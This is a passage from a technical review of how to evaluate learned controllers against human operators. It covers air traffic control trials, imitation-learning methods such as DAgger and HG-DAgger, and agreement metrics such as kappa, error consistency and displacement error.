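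To test for dislike of machine advice, the researchers told the five experienced participants that some solutions came from an air traffic controller and others from automation. Participants accepted 19 of the 20 solutions, so acceptance could barely differ between the two sources. They rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, even though the solutions were the same under both labels. The test therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out a dislike of machine advice.

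The nine trainees tested a more informative display, which made no difference to acceptance. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. Westin and colleagues treat this as a replication of the original effect, but a difference of two acceptances could easily be chance. Inconsistency is still the most plausible explanation for the rejections in the first experiment, though nobody has shown that it explains all of them.

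### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, compared advice based on one person's habits, advice based on a group's habits, and advice from an optimiser that used no human decisions. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each participant first solved six conflict scenarios six times each. Several weeks later, they supervised an automated system that offered all three kinds of advice.

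The team intended to train a separate model for each person but had too little data to do this reliably, so they instead built each personal model from patterns in that person's repeated solutions. A few participants solved a conflict almost identically every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how far apart they kept the pair.

MAHALO also recorded which action participants preferred, not just whether they accepted or rejected the suggestion. They could adjust the suggested heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead.

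No kind of advice was best in every test. In one Italian scenario, participants agreed most with the optimiser. They changed its target separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice and 1.52 for the group advice. The group advice received the lowest agreement ratings in one Swedish scenario, and the optimiser received the lowest in the other.

The likely reason is that the optimisers aimed for different separations. The Italian version planned for about 7 nautical miles between aircraft, and the Swedish version for more than 10. Participants whose usual margins were closer to the optimiser's tended to respond more favourably to it. A model built from a person's record could therefore be a worse guide to what that person would accept than a system that learned nothing from people but happened to use a suitable margin.

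### The noise ceiling

If people disagree with one another, no controller can agree with all of them. The resulting limit on agreement scores is called the noise ceiling. To calculate it, suppose that in state $s$ a randomly chosen operator takes action $a$ with probability $p_s(a)$, and that operators choose independently. The probability that two of them agree is

$$A_s = \sum_a p_s(a)^2$$

A controller that always takes the commonest action matches a randomly chosen operator with probability

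$$M_s = \max_a p_s(a)$$

Always taking the operators' most common action in a state gives a controller the highest possible expected agreement score there. Suppose operators open a valve wide 80% of the time and halfway 20% of the time. Two operators agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A controller that chooses between the two actions in the same proportions also scores 68%, and one that always opens the valve wide scores 80%.

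In general, the best possible score, $M_s$, lies between $A_s$ and $\sqrt{A_s}$. $A_s$ is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is $M_s$. Since $M_s^2$ is one of the terms that add up to $A_s$, $M_s$ can't exceed $\sqrt{A_s}$. The same bounds apply to averages over many states. If operators agree with one another in 70% of states on average, the highest expected score for any controller is between 70% and 84%.

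Suppose two operators agree in 70% of states, and a controller agrees with one of them in 68%. An evaluator cannot tell the controller from another human operator by this score alone. On a test of 500 states, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A much larger test could show that the difference is real, but other pairs of operators might agree in as few as 66% of states or as many as 74%.

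Controllers with similar scores can still behave very differently. Suppose the test has 1,000 states and both operators choose the same action in 700 of them. One controller might match the first operator in 680 of those 700 states and in none of the 300 disputed ones, departing from a shared choice only 20 times. Another might also match the first operator in 680 states, but in all 300 disputed states and only 380 of the others, departing from a shared choice 320 times. Evaluators should therefore report agreed and disputed states separately, and examine the departures from a shared choice first.

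An operator's consistency over time similarly limits how closely a controller can agree with that operator. Measuring this consistency requires letting the same operator choose freely on two occasions. The 75% acceptance rate in MUFASA does not measure it, because participants were responding to a suggestion.

### Whether people agree less in rare states

A noise ceiling measured on ordinary days may be too high for emergencies, but there is little direct evidence either way. In their account of MUFASA 2, Westin and colleagues cite earlier research in which air traffic controllers became less consistent as traffic grew more complex. Complexity is not a reliable proxy for unfamiliarity, though, because complex traffic can be routine and a rare failure can be simple. Westin and colleagues also found that experienced participants behaved more alike than trainees. This might mean that people's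 decisions become more similar with familiarity and would vary more in unfamiliar states, but the groups had only five and nine members.

Training could instead make operators agree more in rare states. Operators who have all practised the same checklist for a pump failure may agree more during the failure than during normal operation, when a dozen valve settings would work. A reasonable guess is that agreement stays high in rare states with a well-practised procedure and falls in new situations without one. None of the experiments above compared rare states with common ones, so they can't settle the question.

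Logs alone will seldom show which action most operators would take. Suppose a log contains three pump failures, each handled by a different operator, and all three operators took the same action. If only 37% of operators would take that action, the chance of all three doing so would still be 0.37³, or about 5%. Three identical responses therefore don't establish that most operators would respond that way.

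### Project Bluebird: assessment by instructors

Instructors regularly judge trainees without a reference action for every moment of an exercise. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, assesses automated agents the same way. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) call the scheme Machine Basic Training in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They adapted it from the five-month introductory course for NATS trainees, which follows requirements set by the UK regulator.

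Trainees on the course practise about thirty exercises in a fictional piece of airspace called Medway and then take tests that they have not seen before. The agents do the same in a simulator. Each agent controls traffic in three test runs of thirty minutes while an instructor watches. The instructor then grades four competencies on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explains the grades in writing:

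- safety, which includes keeping aircraft apart with a margin for the unexpected;
- controlling, or giving effective and timely instructions;
- planning for traffic that will interact later;
- coordination, mainly delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and altitude.

The scheme leaves out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. A separate certified assessor reads the reports from all three runs and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The agent passes only if all four are satisfactory. The scheme has no fixed pass mark, so the assessor may forgive a small isolated error but fail an agent for repeating it.

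This is a closed-loop test, because the agent's instructions determine the traffic it handles next. The instructors in effect apply the fifth reference, the set of acceptable actions, without having to list them in advance.

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that satisfy the safety and exit requirements. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

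| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon failed on safety although no two aircraft came closer than the legal minimum. The course requires instructions to keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or no further instruction arrives, and Falcon's did not always do so. The assessor also noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction by Hawk, although its aircraft stayed far enough apart throughout. Counting only losses of separation would have missed these problems in both agents.

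Human grades are also noisy. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W was 0.64, on a scale from 0 (no agreement in how instructors ranked the runs) to 1 (identical rankings). The average correlation between two instructors was 0.59. Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. It was far above chance, but two instructors could still differ noticeably about the same run. Instructors graded the agents about as consistently as the trainees.

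The grades may also depend on how familiar the technique looks. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in January, partly because its rules came from experts and its solutions looked more like those taught on the course. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) observe that optimisers often produce flight paths that meet every formal requirement but look erratic to air traffic controllers. An unusual path can be a real problem, since a colleague who takes over the traffic has to understand the plan behind it. But a single grade for controlling does not show whether a path has this problem or is only unfamiliar.

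The simulator seems adequate for these exercises. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) replayed trainees' recorded instructions in the simulator for all 31 practice exercises. On average, the aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically of their positions in the college's own simulator. Instructors had suggested these limits because smaller errors would be unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

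The evidence about the agents is more limited. Hawk's developers revised it in response to the January reports, and both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of its improvement may not carry over to other exercises. Neither agent is a learned controller. Pepper and colleagues mention agents trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, but neither round included them. The exercises cover the fundamentals of the job, and Pepper and colleagues write that a comprehensive safety evaluation would also consider rare events such as radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission.

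## Obtaining human actions for states the logs lack

An agreement test needs a human action for every state it includes, and the log has none for many of the states that matter most. No operator has handled the contaminated feed or had to rescue the reactor from a situation that only the controller's mistakes would produce. An evaluator has to obtain those actions from people. They can watch the controller act and say what they would have done, take over from it, respond to a staged emergency in a simulator, or do their normal work while the controller computes its actions in the background. Researchers developed several of these methods to train controllers, but the human actions can also be used as references in a test if the developer keeps them out of the training data.

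### Relabelling the controller's own states

In relabelling, the controller acts and a person gives the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. The best-known version is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
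2. The policy performs the task, and the expert gives an action for every state it visits.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Some versions carry out the expert's action at random moments, mostly in early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy would avoid.

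One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space, with a human expert supplying the steering. Training on more of the expert's own laps did not help, because the laps were so similar that they contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labels, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off. At five labels a second, the 15 rounds required roughly 50 minutes of steering. DAgger also has a mathematical bound on how errors build up, but evaluators benefit mainly from the human actions it produces for off-trajectory states.

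These labels can go out of date because a retrained policy visits different states. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that early policies spend much of their time in states that no longer matter once the robot has learned the task. Testing a finished controller therefore requires labels for states from that controller's own runs.

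### Why labels get worse without feedback

Drivers usually steer by turning the wheel a little, watching how the car responds and adjusting, rather than working out the correct angle in advance. In relabelling, the wheel has no effect on the car, so a driver who sees no response may keep turning it.

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. Pilots normally avoided trees early, so their flights contained no examples of the hard turns needed close to a trunk. When the learned policy did get that close, the pilot indicated the correct turn with a joystick while the policy kept flying. Choosing left or right was easy, but pilots often turned too far because the drone didn't respond to the joystick. They also reacted late, because they had to respond to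 whatever the drone did next. At 1.5 metres per second, the fastest the policy flew in the forest, a half-second delay would pair the pilot's action with a position 75 centimetres too far along.

To improve the labels, the team added a line to the video showing roughly where the pilot's command would take the drone, and let pilots label a recording played at a third of its normal speed. For safety, pilots could also take over or force an emergency landing, so the labels do not cover the most dangerous states.

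Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues also give poor feedback as their reason for replacing relabelling with takeovers in *HG-DAgger*. They argue that people whose commands take effect only some of the time experience something like a delay in the controls, and overcorrect. In their driving simulation, the probability that DAgger carried out the human's action fell from 85% in the first round to about 44% by the fifth, and its results became unstable in the later rounds. They suggest that worse labels were responsible, but they did not measure label quality directly.

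Laskey and colleagues asked ten people to train a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by relabelling and by steering the robot themselves. After 60 runs, policies from relabelling succeeded 40% of the time and policies from direct steering 60%. These success rates measure label quality only indirectly, and the two methods also collected different states. In a separate simulation with a computed expert, the two methods performed about equally well when the learner was flexible enough, even when labels had a 30% chance of a random error. Random errors average out with enough data, so the gap with real people may come from errors that are consistently in one direction, such as turning too far.

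Such errors matter even more to an evaluator than to a developer. If pilots exaggerate every turn, a controller that turns by the right amount will score lower on agreement. The problem is probably smaller for slow decisions. An operator who adjusts a valve every fifteen minutes has time to think through the consequences, and clinicians can judge, on paper, treatments that a patient never received.

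### Takeovers

In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the controller drives until a person sees it entering an unsafe state. The person takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during the recovery become new training examples. Because the person has full control during the recovery, they get normal feedback from their actions.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. They started with a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and refined it over five rounds, with up to 2,000 new actions in each. In the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained only by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The team cautions that there was too little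 test driving for firm conclusions.

Takeovers can also take less time to record than full demonstrations. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover*, the study with the rice-scooping robot, 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers took 466 seconds to record, while 60 full demonstrations took 869 seconds. The study reports similar benefits in two other tasks. The table shows scores over ten trials with the camera mounted on the robot's arm. The folding task gave partial credit for each trouser leg.

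| Training data | Putting a pen in a box | Folding trousers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 full demonstrations | 60% | 57.5% |
| 20 full demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 100% | 70% |
| 60 full demonstrations | 60% | 70% |
| 20 full demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 90% | 82.5% |

The drop from 100% to 90% in the pen task reflects a single trial, so small differences here are weak evidence. The overall pattern still suggests that human actions from states where the controller performs poorly are more useful than further examples of ordinary success.

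Takeovers provide an agreement test with human actions only for states that somebody found alarming. The absence of a takeover does not show agreement, because the operator may have missed the problem, noticed it too late or decided to tolerate it. Suppose a controller acts unacceptably in 50 of 1,000 states and the operator takes over in 30 of them. Counting the other 970 as agreement gives a score of 97%, when the controller acted acceptably in only 95%. The score is only two percentage points too high, but it counts 40% of the unacceptable actions as agreement. Operators who trust the controller more will probably intervene less, which raises the score without any change in the controller.

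Takeovers also leave the most dangerous states unlabeled. Ramakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated this in a simple game in which a controller moves a paddle to catch falling fruit and must avoid bad fruit, which it cannot distinguish from good fruit. A program standing in for a human overseer steered the paddle away before it got underneath a bad fruit, so no labels came from the most dangerous positions. When a later game began near one of those positions, a model trained on the overseer's corrections did not signal that the controller should request help. The researchers reduced the problem by estimating how the game moves from one state to the next and extending each correction to the states that would have followed.

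Choices about what to record can create further gaps. The rice-scooping data include camera images and robot positions from just before each takeover, which help show what led to it, but the operator was not yet steering then. The full demonstrations leave out pauses, including times when the operator stopped the robot. Leaving these out makes sense for teaching a robot to scoop rice, but stopping may be the most important human action in a safety test.

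### Staged emergencies

An evaluator can use a training simulator to create a chosen emergency rather than wait for one to occur. For the pump failure, the evaluator would put a qualified operator at a copy of the control desk, start from normal operation and trigger the fault without warning. The operator would see the simulated reactor respond to each adjustment. The evaluator would repeat the exercise with other operators, then give the controller the same starting conditions and fault. Twenty operators handling ten faults for fifteen minutes each would take 50 hours of operator time, and the evaluator would also have to pay for the simulator.

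Researchers can also test a real machine with simulated hazards. In the car tests by Kelly and colleagues, the road and the parked cars existed only in software, so hitting a parked car did no damage. One driver could see the simulated road and parked cars and controlled the real car with a separate steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored it.

Staging can also reach off-trajectory states. The evaluator replays one of the controller's runs, stops shortly before the trouble and hands the simulation to an operator. Unlike in relabelling, the operator sees the effects of each action. But an operator who takes over in the middle of a developing problem knows less about it than one who has watched the reactor all night, so the operator taking over should see at least the preceding few minutes.

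People may also act differently in an exercise. They expect something to go wrong, nobody can get hurt, and an assessor may be watching. Their reactions are likely to be faster and closer to the written procedure than at the end of a quiet night shift. Disguising repeated scenarios, as the MUFASA project did by rotating traffic patterns, can at least show whether operators respond consistently.

A staged test can only include emergencies that somebody thought of, and the simulator may model them incorrectly. If engineers fitted the simulator to the plant's records, it extrapolates in states outside those records, just as the controller does. An operator might then respond sensibly to a simulated temperature that the real reactor would never reach. A simulator based on the chemistry and physics of the process is safer for such states, although its equations need checking too.

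### Shadow running

In shadow running, a human stays in control while the learned controller receives the same live readings and computes actions without executing them. This is an open-loop test on a log as it is being recorded. The human actions are realistic because the operator is doing the real job with normal feedback, and recording them takes almost no extra effort.

The main drawback of shadow running is how long it takes to collect examples of rare states. If a plant's coolant pump has failed three times in twenty years, the next example would take nearly seven years to occur, on average. A hundred similar plants running the same controller in the background would produce about fifteen examples a year, on average. Shadow running therefore suits large fleets of vehicles or machines better than a single plant.

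Collecting logs for longer or from more plants won't produce off-trajectory states, because the operator's actions always determine the next state. A controller compared against these logs could make the same small error at every step without ever being tested in the states those errors would lead to.

The comparison is harder for controllers that use their own past actions as an input. The drone policy of Ross and colleagues received a smoothed history of earlier commands. During shadow running, that history would have to come from the pilot to match the drone's actual motion. A policy that mostly repeated the last command could then score well, because the pilot would already have corrected the course.

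The six-month review of the controller's recommendations at the butadiene plant in Yokkaichi was close to shadow running, except that the operators saw each recommendation before they acted. Their settings are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than if they had chosen them without seeing the recommendations.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how much the choice of states matters. In the fruit game, they trained models to predict where the controller's action would be unacceptable, using states from three sources:

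- states chosen at random;
- states that the controller reached under an overseer who corrected it;
- states that the overseer reached while playing, with the controller only computing its own action, as in shadow running.

In all three cases the overseer judged the controller's action directly, so the models differed only in the states they learned from. When the overseer objected only to very dangerous actions, the models had F1 scores of 0.70, 0.52 and 0.15 on new states. (F1 penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, and a perfect model scores 1.) The last model did badly because the overseer stayed away from bad fruit, so its data contained almost none of the positions where the controller would go wrong. The same cause would apply in a real plant, but the size of the difference may not carry over, because the overseer was a program and the game was simple.

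Random states did best, and a simulator is usually the only safe place to try them. But in a large system, most random combinations of readings would be physically impossible, so the evaluator would have to choose starting states more carefully.

### Choosing which states to ask about

The drone sent about ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, which is too many for people to label. An evaluator could ask them to label only the states that an OOD detector flags, but many of those will be harmless. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which instead trains a second model to predict where the controller would disagree with its reference policy.

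A state counts as unsafe if the squared difference between the controller's steering $\pi(s)$ and the reference steering $\pi^*(s)$ exceeds a threshold:

$$\left(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\right)^2 > \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.0025$$

Without seeing the reference action, the predictor estimates whether the controller's steering differs from it by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference above 0.0025). When it predicts a difference that large, the reference policy takes over, and those states become new training examples for both the controller and the predictor.

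In a car-racing simulator, a SafeDAgger policy drove on three unfamiliar tracks without crashing after three rounds of training. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of added examples, 70,000 in all, drawn at random from much larger collections. The states SafeDAgger selected were evidently more useful for training than random ones. Even the initial cloned policy completed its test laps when the predictor could switch control to the reference policy, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

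The reference policy was a program with direct access to the positions and speeds of the cars. It did not tire or need feedback, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with a human. The threshold also had no direct connection with danger, because Zhang and Cho set it so that about a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe. The rule ignored braking, so a controller that steered exactly like the reference but failed to brake for a stopped car would have counted as safe.

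Later methods choose states differently. As Kelly and colleagues describe it, EnsembleDAgger lets a learned controller act only while several versions of it roughly agree, but provides no way to set a limit on disagreement. Their own method, HG-DAgger, uses the same kind of disagreement, which they call doubt, and derives the limit from the human's takeovers. It records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values. If the last four of sixteen takeovers happened at doubts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the limit would be 0.4.

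In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below the limit, and 7.5 when it started in states above the limit. Doubt was clearly informative there, although some of the high-doubt starts may have been difficult for any driver. But because the limit is an average, some takeovers must fall below it unless all the values are equal. In the example, two of the four states in which the human took over would count as safe.

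Ramakrishnan and colleagues also used their predictions to decide when a controller should ask for help. In a second game, in which a bird flies between pipes, a controller that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. With a predictor trained on a tolerant overseer's corrections, the controller asked 14% of the time and scored −125. With a predictor trained on the overseer's own play and judgements, it asked 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. The overseer had flown low in the dangerous area, so the predictor had learned nothing about the high path the controller would take.

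All these predictors learn from states in which someone has already provided a human or reference action. They have to extrapolate to other states, where they are least reliable and the evaluator needs them most. SafeDAgger's predictor also uses the controller's internal description of the camera image. If that description makes an ambulance look like any other white vehicle, the predictor cannot detect that the controller should pull over. Zhang and Cho expect the predictor to be more robust than the controller because it learns from additional examples and has an easier task, such as distinguishing a crowded road from an empty one. That may be true for busy traffic, but their test tracks came from the same simulator as the training tracks, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

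SafeDAgger can also preserve its predictor's mistakes. It adds only the states that the predictor flags, so a dangerous state that the predictor misclassifies as safe never receives a label that could correct the error. A high overall detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose a controller disagrees with operators in 1,000 familiar states and 50 unfamiliar ones, and the predictor flags 950 of the familiar states but only 20 of the unfamiliar ones. It has found 92% of all disagreements but missed 60% of those in unfamiliar states.

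An evaluator can partly check the unflagged states by asking people what they would do in a random sample of them. If people agree with the controller in all 300 sampled states, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate among unflagged states is below about 1%. But if one state in 10,000 involves a pump failure, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. The evaluator therefore still has to add known hazards deliberately, whether or not the predictor flags them.

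The table shows which kinds of OOD state each method can supply with a human action.

| Method | Rare state | New situation | Off-trajectory state | Look-alike state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | If it occurs while the controller acts | If it occurs while the controller acts | Yes, until someone stops the run for safety | If the person can see what the controller's inputs leave out |
| Takeover | If it occurs and alarms someone | If it occurs and alarms someone | Yes, but often only before the worst danger | If the person notices the problem |
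| Staged emergency | Yes, if the simulator represents it well | If someone thinks of it and builds it | Yes, by starting from one of the controller's own runs | If the simulator shows the person the missing circumstance |
| Shadow running | Yes, after a long wait or with a large fleet | If it occurs | No | If it occurs and the person can see the missing circumstance |

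## Measures of match between a controller and a human

An evaluator who has a human action for each test state still needs a formula to turn the pairs of human and controller actions into a score, and different formulas can give opposite results. Every common measure sometimes gives a dangerous controller a good score or a harmless one a bad score.

### Raw agreement in common and rare states

When there are only a few possible actions, such as opening a valve, holding it or closing it, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of states in which the controller and the human choose the same action. With $a_i$ for the controller's action in state $i$ and $h_i$ for the human's, it is

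$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = h_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = h_i]$ is 1 if the actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

Common states dominate this average. Suppose a test has 980 common states and 20 rare ones, and the controller agrees with the human in 931 of the common states and 8 of the rare ones. Its overall score is 93.9%, but its score in the rare states is 40%. The overall score would be 93.1% if the controller disagreed in all 20 rare states and 95.1% if it agreed in all of them. An evaluator should therefore report a separate score for each level of rarity, and choose the rarity groups before seeing the results.

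Twenty states give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure is about 22% to 61%. Even perfect agreement would leave a lot of doubt, because a controller that disagrees with operators 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of agreeing with them in all 20 states (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

These calculations also assume that the 20 states are independent, and states from the same incident are not. If $n$ states come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth about

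$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent states. Twenty snapshots from four pump failures, five from each, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 4.8. Taking more snapshots of the same four failures would add very little.

### Cohen's kappa

High agreement can come from an action that both sides take most of the time. Suppose the human and the controller each hold the valve in 90% of states, open it in 5% and close it in 5%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree in 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 81.5% of states. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap to perfect agreement the controller closes:

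$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_a p_C(a)\,p_H(a)$$

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, $p_e = \sum_a p_C(a)\,p_H(a)$, where $p_C(a)$ and $p_H(a)$ are the shares of states in which the controller and the human take action $a$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raw agreement is 86% and $p_e$ is 0.815, kappa is (0.86 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or only 0.24.

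Kappa does not depend on how far apart the controller's and the human's actions are. The table shows two controllers tested on the same 1,000 states, both with a raw agreement of 86% and a kappa of 0.24.

| Human action | Controller A closes / holds / opens | Controller B closes / holds / opens |
|---|---|---|
| Close (50 states) | 10 / 30 / 10 | 15 / 35 / 0 |
| Hold (900 states) | 30 / 840 / 30 | 35 / 830 / 35 |
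| Open (50 states) | 10 / 30 / 10 | 0 / 35 / 15 |

Controller A does the opposite of what the human did in 20 states, and controller B never does. Weighted kappa can show the difference. It gives each pair of actions a penalty $w_{ab}$ and compares the total penalty with the total expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,p_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,p_C(a)\,p_H(b)}$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of states in which the controller takes action $a$ and the human takes action $b$. With a penalty of 1 for holding when the human moved the valve, or moving it when the human held, and 4 for moving it the opposite way, controller A gets 0 and controller B gets 0.30. Someone has to choose the penalties, though, and a penalty of 4 is only a guess at how much worse an opposite action is.

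Kappa can also fail in the rare states that matter most. Suppose all operators open the valve in each of 20 pump failures, as their procedure requires, and the controller opens it in 19. Raw agreement is 95%, but kappa is zero because the human action never varies, which makes the agreement expected by chance 95% as well. Raw agreement is more informative for a group of states with one obvious response.

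### Error consistency

Error consistency, a measure that vision researchers use to compare image-recognition systems with people, applies the same correction to mistakes. It requires a correct action for each state. The observed consistency $c_o$ is the share of states in which human and controller are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $q_H$ and $q_C$, the consistency expected by chance is

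$$c_e = q_C q_H + (1-q_C)(1-q_H)$$

and error consistency is $(c_o - c_e)/(1 - c_e)$.

Suppose the controller and the human each choose correctly in 900 of 1,000 states. If 80 of their 100 mistakes fall in the same states, they are both right in 880 states and both wrong in 80, so their observed agreement $c_o$ is 96%. Agreement expected by chance is 82%, which gives an error consistency of 0.78. If they share only 10 mistakes, error consistency is zero.

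When a human supervises a controller, lower error consistency between them is safer because a supervisor with different weaknesses could catch most of the controller's mistakes. A supervisor who shares its weaknesses would probably approve many of them. High error consistency is therefore evidence that the controller resembles a human, but it is not evidence that the controller is safe.

The measure counts two opposite mistakes as consistent, such as a human closing a valve and a controller opening it when the right action is to leave it where it is. It is also hard to use in new situations, where the correct action may be unknown.

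### Distances between settings and paths

For continuous actions, such as a valve position, exact agreement is almost impossible, so evaluators measure the size of the difference. Mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - h_i)^2$$

Squaring gives large errors more weight, but averaging can still hide a single large error. Suppose one controller differs from the operator by 3 percentage points in each of 100 states, while another matches the operator exactly in 99 states and differs by 30 points in the last, a pump failure. Both have an MSE of 9. Under mean absolute error, which does not square the differences, the second controller appears ten times better, at 0.3 points against 3.

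A low mean squared error (MSE) can hide a controller's failure to match rare human actions, and there are more ways for this to happen when each action has several parts. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to represent a driving action, either as steering, throttle and brake commands or as a list of positions the car should reach. Suppose a human driver leaves the brake alone 98% of the time and presses it halfway 2% of the time. A controller that never brakes would have an MSE of only 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 on the brake command.

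For a list of positions, the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and the reference position at each of $T$ moments:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \right\rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the controller's planned position and $x_t$ the reference position. With four positions a second for five seconds, a car that plans to drive at 16.5 metres per second where the human drove at 15 has an ADE of 3.9 metres. On an empty road, the difference is probably harmless. A car that matches the human's speed but drives 1 metre further left, into oncoming traffic, has an ADE of only 1 metre, the same as if it drove 1 metre further right, onto a wide shoulder.

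A controller can achieve a low ADE without perceiving the road. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, cite studies of the nuScenes driving dataset in which simply extending the car's past motion gave strong results without camera images. This method works while the car continues as before, but it would fail when a hazard calls for a change of course.

### Likelihood and distributions

Some policies give a probability to every action, and an evaluator can ask how much probability they gave to what the human did. The average log-likelihood is

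$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(h_i \mid s_i)$$

which is the behaviour cloning loss with the sign reversed, measured on test states. It handles two acceptable responses better than a distance does. Where drivers split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, a policy that gives each side 50% scores well, while one that concentrates on the average path scores badly.

The same loss can indicate a good match in one state and a poor match in another. A loss of 0.50 is the best possible in a state where operators open a valve wide 80% of the time and halfway 20% of the time. If every operator opens it wide, the same loss means that the policy gives this action a probability of only 61%.

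Likelihood also doesn't depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability among other actions. Suppose a policy gives the human's action 98% and shutting off the coolant 2%. Its loss is only 0.02, but if the controller picks actions according to these probabilities, it will shut off the coolant in one of every 50 such states, on average. Another policy that gives the human's action 70% and an equally safe action 30% is harmless, but has a higher loss of 0.36.

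If several people have responded to the same state, an evaluator can compare the whole range of human actions with the policy's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - p_s(a)\right|$$

where $p_s(a)$ is the share of operators who take action $a$ in state $s$. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. If the operators split 80:20 between wide and halfway, a controller with the same split has a distance of 0, and one that always opens the valve wide has a distance of 0.2, even though always opening it wide gives the highest expected agreement. A controller built to match the full distribution would also reproduce the operators' occasional slips.

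Total variation doesn't account for how different the actions are. Moving 20% of the probability from a half-open valve to one that is 55% open gives a distance of 0.2, and so does moving it to a closed valve. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so the two distances are 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point and 0.2 × 50 = 10 percentage points.

These comparisons have to be made state by state. Both controllers in the kappa example hold, open and close the valve exactly as often as the human over the whole test, so the distance between each controller's overall distribution and the human's is zero. But rare states seldom have enough human responses for a separate comparison. With three responses to a pump failure, a controller that exactly reproduces the operators' 80:20 split would have an average total variation distance of 0.205 from the recorded responses.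 A controller that always opens the valve wide would do slightly better, with an average distance of 0.200.

### Comparing consequences

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by comparing what the actions would lead to. If $\ell(s,a)$ is the expected harm from taking action $a$ in state $s$, the controller's excess harm compared with the human is

$$g(s) = \ell(s,a) - \ell(s,h)$$

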